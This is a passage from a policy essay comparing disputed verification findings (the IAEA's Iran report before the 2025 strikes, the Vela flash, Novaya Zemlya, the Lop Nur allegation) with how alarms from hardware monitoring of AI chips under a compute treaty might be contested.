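The two dates may be close for another reason. According to *The Israel–Iran War*, published by the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, Israel chose 13 June because it was the day after Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear agreement expired. The Board holds one of its regular meetings in June, so the vote and the deadline could have fallen in the same week by chance.

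Israel attacked Iran on Friday 13 June, two days before the next round of American–Iranian talks was due and on the day of a planned IAEA inspection. A senior Israeli politician had said on 12 June that Israel was prepared to strike if the talks failed, according to Iran International's *Iran condemns IAEA nuclear resolution as 'politically driven'* (2025). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that same day, and inspectors were to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

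Defenders of the attack can answer that waiting was dangerous. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that by the spring Israeli analysts feared they might not detect Iran assembling a weapon in time. It also cites a CIA assessment that Iran was researching a crude device that would take about six months to produce. When he announced the attack, Netanyahu said that Iran could make a weapon "in a very short time", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. But US intelligence held that Iran's leaders had not ordered a weapon, and Netanyahu later acknowledged that Iran had been months or a year away from one, according to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*. If so, Israel could have waited two days for the talks.

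The answer therefore depends on which finding people mean. If the Board had postponed its vote, Israel would almost certainly have attacked anyway, so the non-compliance verdict was at most a pretext. The 60 per cent uranium was probably a real reason, because without it Israel would have had a much weaker case that it was running out of time and might not have won American support. That does not make the attack lawful or wise. Israel could have been sincerely worried about the stockpile and still have used the verdict for diplomatic cover. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war, although Netanyahu's main public argument was about how quickly Iran could build a bomb.

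### Iran's charge of bias

Iran had objected to the report before the vote. It warned in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 June, that the report would have "ramifications far beyond" its dealings with the agency. Iran complained that Grossi had relied on Israeli intelligence, had reopened questions that the Board closed in 2015, and had devoted 9 of 22 pages to four sites although the Board had named only two.

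The complaint about Israeli intelligence deserves a serious answer, because Israel was Iran's enemy and was sabotaging its nuclear programme. A photograph or document from Israel is poor evidence unless somebody can check it. But inspectors took their own samples at several of the sites and found particles of man-made uranium, which Iran had to explain regardless of who had suggested where to look.

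Iran blamed sabotage. It said its security services had recently found clues that somebody had contaminated the sites deliberately, and it promised to send documents. Israel had a motive and had operated inside Iran before, so sabotage was conceivable. However, the agency said that particles at Turquzabad had the same signature as particles at an Iranian laboratory where scientists had experimented with uranium metal. A saboteur would have had to obtain matching uranium and plant it in places that also showed signs of a clean-up. Iran replied that it had never received the information about the match, a complaint the agency should have been able to settle by sharing that information. Iran did not produce evidence that persuaded the agency, and by its own account it had no other explanation for the particles.

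The argument about 2015 is weaker. That year, the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work as part of a nuclear deal. The Arms Control Association points out that the newer investigation concerned missing nuclear material, which Iran must account for however old it is. It adds that Iran could have done so without confessing to a weapons programme.

Grossi's statement to CNN gave Iran another complaint. Baqaei told him that it was "too late" and that he had "obscured this truth" in a biased report. The charge is unfair, because the report included the sentence about "no credible indications", and the Arms Control Association quoted it before the Board voted. Iran has a better argument against the governments that drafted the resolution and left that sentence out, although the breaches were real whatever the Board's motives. Alvira also defends the agency by separating the secretariat's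 technical work from the Board's political decision. Alvira thinks Iran used the attacks as a smokescreen to avoid questions it had failed to answer for years.

### The loss of access

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. By the agency's standard, it should be able to detect within a month if enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb has been diverted, and on 30 July it reminded Iran that a check was overdue. In a report of 3 September, the IAEA (2025) said it could no longer give "any conclusion or assurance" about Iran's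 nuclear programme.

Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on 9 September on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities, but Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding full access, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, and Iran cancelled the agreement in response. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, thought that both the 60 per cent uranium and some centrifuges had probably survived the bombing.

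The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) notes that Trump repeatedly said Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat, although his administration had said after the 2025 strikes that they had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear facilities. Both statements could be true only if Iran had rebuilt its programme in eight months or could build a bomb without those facilities. Inspectors might have been able to check either possibility, but they had no access. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Push from Saudis, Israel helped move Trump to attack Iran* (2026) reports that Israel and Saudi Arabia had lobbied Trump for weeks, which suggests motives beyond the nuclear threat. There was no new inspection finding to cite, so the nuclear argument for the 2026 war rested on government intelligence and on uncertainty that the 2025 bombing had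 helped to create.

On 10 June 2026 the Board again demanded information and access, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the published resolution, refers to the agency's lack of access for nearly a year but does not mention the attacks. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, complained that the Board had described the situation "as if nothing had happened", according to Newsday (2026), which adds that American aircraft had struck Iran early that day. The attacks did not cancel Iran's obligations, but the complaint was justified because a reader could not learn from the resolution why inspectors had left.

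In September the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, where in October Grossi asked for immediate access. Iran has still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. On 19 November Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason inspectors could not return. Iran asked whether the demand was anything but an attempt "to gather intelligence for a renewed attack", according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

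Iran's fear is reasonable because an inspection report could help an enemy find the surviving uranium. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret bomb programme than it would have been before June 2025. But the uranium is dangerous whatever Iran's reason for refusing. The agency puts the stock enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. In November the agency suggested "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. These might let Iran begin with places that reveal less about where the uranium is.

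### Whether inspectors should consider how governments will use a report

Baqaei said after the attack that "misleading narratives have dire consequences", and demanded accountability. He was accusing Grossi of dishonesty, but an honest report can have dire consequences too. Newspapers had already reported Israel's preparations when Grossi delivered his assessment. Someone who delivers a document that might help start a war seems to bear some responsibility for what follows, and officials in most other jobs have to consider the foreseeable effects of their work.

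Softening a finding also has foreseeable effects, and they favour one side. If Grossi had played down the undeclared sites to deprive Israel of an argument, he would have protected Iran from the consequences of its breaches, and the Board would have voted without knowing what inspectors had found. Governments would also learn to exploit the practice. Iran could get milder reports by warning of dire consequences, and Israel could cast doubt on any mild report by saying that fear of war had shaped it. Grossi told Al Jazeera that it was "absolutely absurd" to call the report a green light for an attack, according to The National (2025).

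The counterfactual test also gives a reason not to soften findings. If a finding is only a pretext, the government would have attacked without it, so withholding it would not have prevented the attack. Softening a report can prevent a war only when the finding matters to the government that wants to attack or to others whose support it needs. Governments most need an accurate report in those cases, and an inspector who softened it would be making their decision for them.

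Governments on the Board, by contrast, have to decide what to do about a finding. The Arms Control Association accepted that Iran had broken its obligations but argued against a resolution while the talks continued. It predicted that Iran would retaliate by expanding its nuclear work or cooperating less, and that the escalation could increase the risk of war. Iran announced a new enrichment facility within hours of the vote. War began the next day, but Israel's earlier plans suggest that postponing the vote would not have prevented it. The Board could have waited without hiding anything, because its members already had the assessment.

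Grossi could also have made his report harder to misuse without weakening it. The report opened with the Board's request and the basis for the assessment. He could have stated there, next to the conclusion that Iran had broken its obligations, that the agency had no credible sign of a current secret programme. That would have been just as accurate, and harder for the drafters of the resolution to leave out. His clearest public explanations of what the evidence did not show came in interviews after the bombing had begun.

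## Instrument alarms that were dismissed or read too strongly

Iran could accuse Grossi of writing his report for Israel's benefit. Instrument readings aren't open to that charge, but people can still dispute what caused them, because a reading shows only that a light flashed or the ground shook. Governments have quarrelled over readings from suspected nuclear tests since the 1970s, and those quarrels are the closest precedent for alarms from monitored AI chips.

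### The double flash of 1979

In 1963 a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States began launching Vela satellites to detect violations. Later Vela satellites carried two optical sensors that recorded how the brightness of a flash changed over time. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The fireball is very bright at first, but within thousandths of a second the expanding shock wave makes the surrounding air opaque, which hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave weakens, the air clears and the fireball brightens again for longer. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before September 1979, and other evidence confirmed that each came from a nuclear test.

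On 22 September 1979, both sensors on one satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light like that from a nuclear explosion. The sensors did not take pictures, so the source could have been anywhere in a 3,000-mile area that included the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the tip of Africa, according to the National Security Archive (2006). No government announced a test. Suspicion fell on Israel, South Africa, or the two together.

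Two U.S. government panels disagreed about the flash. A panel of scientists working for the CIA concluded that it was likely a nuclear test; the National Security Archive (2016) was the first to publish that panel's report. A larger White House panel, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably something else, but did not rule out a test.

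*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) re-examined the White House panel's main reason for doubting that the satellite had detected a nuclear explosion, which was a mismatch between its two sensors. One sensor was more sensitive than the other, but if both had recorded the same distant explosion, the ratio between their readings should have stayed about the same. It changed during the second pulse. A small object near the satellite could change the ratio, because it might be nearer the centre of one sensor's view than the other's. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The panel also had no confirmed fallout as evidence of an explosion, although Air Force planes had searched for some.

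The mismatch was a fair reason for doubt, but it did not make the meteoroid theory likely. The debris would have had to reproduce both pulses, with roughly the right timing, in both sensors. According to *The Vela Incident*, an article on Space.com, the panel never presented a model of how this could happen, and Wright and De Geer found the flash "consistent with a nuclear explosion" after reviewing modern research on space dust and high-speed impacts. The panel's best defence is that the satellites recorded a vast number of stray flashes, so even a very unlikely accident could have happened once.

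De Geer and Wright presented more evidence in a second paper in 2018. The US Naval Research Laboratory had analysed underwater sounds and thought they came from an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. An American scientist had found iodine-131 in the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in Melbourne in the following weeks. Nuclear fission produces iodine-131, and half of it decays every eight days, so the source must have been recent. But the quantities were tiny, and the laboratory's full analysis of the sounds is not public.

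A finding that the flash was a nuclear test would have caused political trouble for President Jimmy Carter. Israel had ratified the 1963 treaty, and under a 1977 American law, any country that newly exploded a nuclear device could lose aid. Carter had brokered peace between Israel and Egypt six months before the flash, was trying to get an arms treaty with the Soviet Union through the Senate, and faced an election in 1980. The National Security Archive reports that one senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations". In February 1980, Carter wrote in his diary, which he published thirty years later, that American scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test.

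The panel may still have been sincere in its doubts. It gave a technical reason that other scientists could test, and accepting a convenient argument is dismissal only if its convenience is the reason for accepting it. The government's handling is harder to defend, because the government owned the satellite, chose the panel, kept most of the data secret and would have had to deal with the consequences of finding a nuclear test. A nuclear test now looks like the better explanation, but outsiders had to wait decades for enough of the record to argue the case properly.

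### A tremor under the Kara Sea

Underground tests give off no visible flash, so monitors rely mainly on seismometers. Explosions and earthquakes both send two main kinds of wave through rock. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction they travel, while S waves are slower and shake it from side to side. At the distances that matter here, the delay between their arrivals grows by about 9 seconds for every 100 kilometres, so a single station can estimate how far away the source is. The relative strength of the waves helps identify the cause. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and makes relatively strong P waves, while an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slip past each other, makes stronger S waves.

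On 16 August 1997, seismic stations around the world recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Less than a year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of any size. CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. The Washington Times reported the suspicion twelve days after the event, and spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments said the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia said it was an undersea earthquake and demanded an apology. Its foreign ministry suggested that the charge was connected to the US Senate's debate on ratifying the treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIAN NUCLEAR TEST ON NOVAYA ZEMLYA*.

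By then seismologists outside the government had located the tremor in the Kara Sea, where it could only have been an earthquake, according to Richards and Kim (1997) in *Nature*. They could do this because seismic data from several countries were openly available. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a technical report, shows that they needed little of this data. A station at Kevo in northern Finland had recorded earlier nuclear tests on the island. In August 1997 the delay between P and S waves at Kevo was longer than it had been for those tests, which put the tremor at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. A difference of 80 kilometres lengthens the delay by about 7 seconds, far too much to be a misreading. Records from a second station, on Spitsbergen, placed the source under the sea more than 100 kilometres south-east of the site.

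The waves also looked like those of an earthquake. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported a strong consensus on this among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada. Britain, Norway and Canada were American allies, and none had a reason to protect Russia.

Officials were much slower to back down. In late September one of them still called the event "unresolved". On 4 November the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel, which found that the tremor was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site. The panel would not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. As the Arms Control Association noted in *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test that would have been 130 kilometres from the test site.

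The analysts' mistake was understandable, because the tremor came when someone watching Novaya Zemlya might have expected one. The same CIA panel agreed that Russia had been conducting nuclear weapons-related experiments at the site in mid-August. The experiments and the tremor each made the other look more suspicious, although only the date connected them. The open data let a seismologist in Norway or New York show exactly why the accusation was wrong, though they could not force anyone in Washington to retract it.

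The affair still did some damage. FAS expected it to play a key role in the argument over whether anyone could verify the treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts about verification. Novaya Zemlya could instead have given senators more confidence in verification, since the instruments had located a very small earthquake within days.

### The accusation over Lop Nur

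The CTBT has still not entered into force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The CTBTO, the organisation the treaty sets up, already runs 307 of the 337 planned monitoring facilities, which measure waves in the ground, oceans and air and collect radioactive particles and gases.

On 6 February 2026, U.S. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired the day before. DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. He gave no evidence. According to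 Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its test ban obligations.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, answered the same day that its stations had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said in an interview that this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, and accused the United States of fabricating a pretext to resume its own tests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

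Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said that the monitoring system had in fact detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The system can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and Floyd said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

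Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread because it did not mention the tremors. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found the change hard to explain. Li's use of the first statement is less excusable, because Li left out the 500-tonne limit that Floyd had given in its opening sentence. The Americans were alleging a muffled explosion, which the system would probably have failed to identify, so its failure to identify one was weak evidence for China. Similarly, a search in Iraq that found nothing meant little if inspectors had a poor chance of finding anything.

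The Americans also claimed more than the recording could support. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that he called it "a probable explosion" in Geneva a few days later. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, independently detected the signal and agreed that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as expected from an explosion. But Liang reports that NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

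A single station also gives a poor location. The station in Kazakhstan is an array of seismometers, so analysts can estimate a tremor's direction from the order in which a wave reaches the instruments. They estimate its distance from the delay between the P and S waves. Both estimates can be far off when the signal is faint. Osugi puts Floyd's coordinates for the two tremors well over 100 kilometres from the test site, and they are almost 60 kilometres from each other. The coordinates are probably too uncertain to rule out any explanation. If they were accurate, they would rule out the most incriminating explanation for a pair of tremors, an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity.

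Faint tremors are common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the monitoring system's data for signals resembling those of past events nearby. The official bulletin listed one event for the three days around 22 June in an area roughly 750 kilometres across. Kitov's method found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Their times of day suggested that most came from mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed these detections, and Kitov does not single out the disputed signal. Even so, a small tremor somewhere near Lop Nur on a given day needs no special explanation.

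### How decoupling enlarges a small signal

NORSAR estimated that an explosion in close contact with the rock would have needed a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT to produce the recorded signal, and the State Department estimated 10 tonnes. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences estimated that setting off an explosion in a cavity in hard rock like Lop Nur's could make it look 20 to 40 times smaller. If China had used such a cavity, the explosion would have had to be about 60 to 600 tonnes to produce the same signal.

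| Apparent size | True size if the cavity hid it 20-fold | True size if the cavity hid it 40-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 600 tonnes |

SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German research institute, uses the middle row and argues that the explosion was probably nuclear because 200 to 400 tonnes is too much for the chemical explosions that weapons scientists may legally set off. This argument is circular, because the figure is that large only if China used a cavity, and the signal is no evidence that it did. The paper also describes the tremors as two distinguishable explosions beneath the test site, which neither the CTBTO nor NORSAR was willing to say. The paper concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

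Christopher Wright, who had argued that the Vela flash was consistent with a nuclear explosion, was unconvinced this time. He told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have caused the shaking. Nothing made public about the signal showed that it came from an explosion, that any explosion was nuclear, or that it took place at the test site. The public case over Lop Nur rests on one faint recording, without the several kinds of evidence that supported the Vela case.

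The United States may know more than it has disclosed. Its planes can collect radioactive gas that leaks from a nuclear test, and its agencies might have overheard Chinese scientists. According to UNITED24 Media, the Washington Post reported in March that US intelligence believes China has carried out a series of very small tests at Lop Nur. Outsiders cannot assess undisclosed evidence, and earlier claims about Iraq that relied on secret sources were badly wrong.

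China could do more to clear itself. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers but keeps most of the data from foreigners. Paul Richards, who helped correct the Novaya Zemlya accusation, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely had the relevant records and should point to them. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. Russia benefited in 1997 from open stations in neighbouring countries, and if the 2020 tremors were natural, China is denying itself the same defence by keeping its data secret.

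China's charge of a pretext is premature, because the United States has not yet taken the action that the pretext would justify. President Trump had announced in October 2025, before the allegation became public, that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others, but his energy secretary later said that such tests would not include nuclear explosions. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, adds that the experiment imitated decoupling. If the United States shares the recordings, they could be useful to everyone, because they would show what a muffled explosion of known size looks like.

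### Why the test ban organisation leaves the verdict to states

The CTBTO says so little partly because the treaty's drafters wanted it that way. Osugi explains that, under the treaty's protocol, member states make the final judgement on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, and the CTBTO has no mandate to calculate an explosion's yield. The FFM in Syria was less restricted, since it could conclude that somebody had used a chemical weapon. Analysts at the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna work out when and where the ground shook and send the results to every state that has signed the treaty.

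The arrangement has kept the data out of dispute. Washington and Beijing both cited the CTBTO in February 2026, and neither accused it of faking or hiding a recording, whereas at Douma the parties argued over the samples, the cylinders and the inspectors. An organisation that never finds a state guilty of a violation is also easier for nuclear powers to join and fund. Every signatory gets the same data, so a country without spy satellites does not have to trust an American or Chinese summary.

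A government can quote only the half of a careful CTBTO statement that suits it, and the CTBTO has no authority to rule that the government has misused the data. The closest Floyd could come to such a ruling was to say that the cause of the two faint tremors was impossible to assess. A small country without its own seismologists has to choose which foreign expert to believe. The CTBTO had to use judgement too. Somebody in Vienna had to decide that the tremors did not count as "consistent with" a nuclear test and that the first statement could leave them out.

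The treaty's drafters did not expect recordings alone to settle such cases. Robert Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the monitoring system "was never meant to stand alone" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). The treaty also lets states demand explanations from one another, encourages them to give notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes, and provides for inspectors to search the ground. An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, so an accused state would have no veto. Inspectors could use gravity and electrical measurements to look for a hidden cavity. None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, so the CTBTO has no means of answering any question it raises about a small event.

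Governments can still agree to something similar voluntarily. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September report in the Wall Street Journal that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its arsenal, amid doubts over its compliance with the test ban. By October the United States was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Any short-lived radioactive gas from June 2020 has decayed, but visitors could still find a cavity in the granite if China let them into the right tunnel.

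## How an AI hardware alarm could be disputed

Seismologists outside the American government could correct the Novaya Zemlya accusation because stations in several countries had recorded the same waves. A computation inside a data centre produces no such waves, so an AI treaty would have to rely on instruments in or beside the chips, often on a rival's territory. Few outsiders would have their own data to check an alarm against.

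### What exists and what researchers have proposed

Basic attestation is an established technique. When a machine starts, a security chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads and combines the fingerprints into one value, which depends on what loaded and in what order. The chip signs this value with a secret key, and a checker compares it with the value expected for approved software. The checker sends a new random number with each request so that nobody can answer with an old report.

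Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested hardware-rooted attestation on a simulated security chip. The check returned "attested" for an unaltered system, "contested" when the AI model's fingerprint had changed, and "expired" when an old report was sent again. It also rejected a forged record of what the AI had done. Because the chip was simulated, the experiment shows that the procedure works but not that real hardware would withstand an attacker.

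A more ambitious proposal would seal a second processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. This processor would report on the chip's work and could stop it from breaking agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how rival states might use such devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Until those methods were ready, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

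Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence so that no finding depends on a single signal. The layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that each layer, once fully built, could check compliance on its own.

There are serious doubts about the security features inside AI chips. Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their designs, and nobody can repair most flaws in a chip after it leaves the factory. Replacing four million insecure AI chips would cost about $120 billion. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. A government that wanted to reject an alarm from a chip could therefore cite some respectable evidence that such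 chips can be compromised.

### A gap in the attested record

Suppose a monitored data centre has 20,000 chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Over 30 days they can supply 14.4 million chip-hours. Signed reports account for 95 per cent of that time, leaving 720,000 chip-hours unaccounted for. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could have done about 10²⁴ calculations in those missing hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban any training run larger than that. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities.

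The accused state would first dispute the finding. The same gap would appear if the whole site had lost power for 36 hours, a software update had changed the fingerprints, or a signing key had expired. Sokolov's categories help because an "expired" report means only that the checker lacks current evidence, whereas a "contested" one means that the evidence conflicts with the operator's account. A power meter could rule out the blackout, but it would be much worse at showing what the chips were computing while the power was on.

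The technical body could ask the operator to declare the missing work, then re-run random parts of it on computers that both sides trust. Even an honest operator might fail at first, because computers round numbers as they go, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove such differences fairly easily, but both sides would have to agree on the method before an alarm. Any chip-hours the operator could not explain would be "unaccounted for", like Iraq's bombs.

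A low limit makes the accounting much harder. The draft requires states to report in advance any training run above 10²² calculations, which this data centre could in theory finish in about 22 minutes. Signed reports covering 99.9 per cent of the month would still leave time for two such runs. Baker and colleagues mostly limit their methods to thousands of chips running for months, partly because smaller violations can be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

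Working out who was responsible would be harder than it was in Iraq. The company that runs the data centre may rent its chips to hundreds of customers. The culprit could be a customer, the company, the government or an intruder, and the supplier of the monitoring equipment might have caused the alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations. A cloud company or host government should notice a violation on its own machines before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report it would suggest complicity. This inference is reasonable for a training run that fills a building for months, but weaker for a 5 per cent gap, which a careless operator could miss. A guilty government could also avoid suspicion by reporting one of its own companies first.

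A proven training run above 10²⁴ calculations would nearly settle the compliance verdict, as the 150-kilometre limit did for Iraq's missiles, but a gap big enough to hold such a run would not. The draft partly deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the inspected state, which must switch off any hardware about which the technical body cannot get enough assurance. The draft also settles intent by definition. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a company that broke the limit to build a better translation program would be treated legally the same as one trying to build superintelligence. This stops cheats from using an innocent purpose as an excuse, but governments could easily cite the presumption as though it were evidence.

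After an alarm, temporarily shutting down the chips involved is the quickest way to make sure no violation continues on them. But it also idles billions of dollars' worth of a competitor's equipment, so the accused would have an obvious reason to call the alarm a pretext.

### Secrecy, speed and missing traces

Weapons inspectors could often find physical evidence long after the event. They found uranium particles in Iran years after the work that left them, and dug up Iraqi bombs after more than a decade. But an AI model is a file that its owner can copy, move or delete, and the chips that trained it look the same afterwards. Inspectors may therefore have nothing to examine unless someone was recording during training.

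There is also no agreed sign of a forbidden computation, whereas the experts who disagreed about the Vela flash agreed on what a nuclear explosion should look like. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a chip's work from its power use would be difficult if a government was trying to disguise it, but think it might be feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like. They see more promise in limiting connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

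The evidence would also be hard to make public. Records detailed enough to prove a violation might contain a company's model, its code and its customers' data. Designers therefore want the checking equipment to release as little as possible, ideally only a yes or no. Outsiders could argue about the crater at Douma because the OPCW published its measurements, but they could not inspect the reasoning behind a "no". Baker and colleagues would let the equipment release more when a result is ambiguous, but even a few thousand characters might reveal a valuable algorithm.

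Governments would have little time to work any of this out. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and its drafters say that even five may be too long. If the data centre in the example used all its chips, it could do 10²⁴ calculations in 36 hours, enough for a forbidden training run, and could complete more than three such runs in five days. A short deadline limits the damage from real cheating, but it also makes governments more likely to act before anyone has checked the alarm, as the United States, Britain and France did in Syria in 2018.

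### China's questions about the H20

A company from one of the rival countries would also have designed most of the hardware. Nvidia, which is American, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and in 2025 China publicly questioned whether it could trust them.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "back doors", hidden functions that would let an outsider track or control the chip, and asked for supporting documents. The United States had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

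Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The statement refers to "serious security issues" without describing them, cites American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and attributes to unnamed American experts the view that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was "already mature". None of this was direct evidence that the H20 contained either technology. The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, had been before Congress only since May, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. If anything, their proposal to require tracking suggests that they did not think the chips already had it.

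But the US government was interested in tracking chips. A week before the summons, its AI Action Plan had recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of rival countries. The word "existing" gave China a fair reason to ask what Nvidia's chips could already do.

China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. American officials had said publicly that selling the H20 would help slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had advised people in sensitive jobs to use Chinese chips. The security complaint may therefore have been partly a pretext, but a government with no chip industry to protect might have asked the same questions.

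Nvidia had the same problem as a disarmed Iraq, since it had to prove that something did not exist. An AI chip has billions of transistors, and its full design is a trade secret that Nvidia would not want to hand to Beijing. The company's public answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, flatly denied the allegation and argued that such controls are always a bad idea, saying, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor." It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

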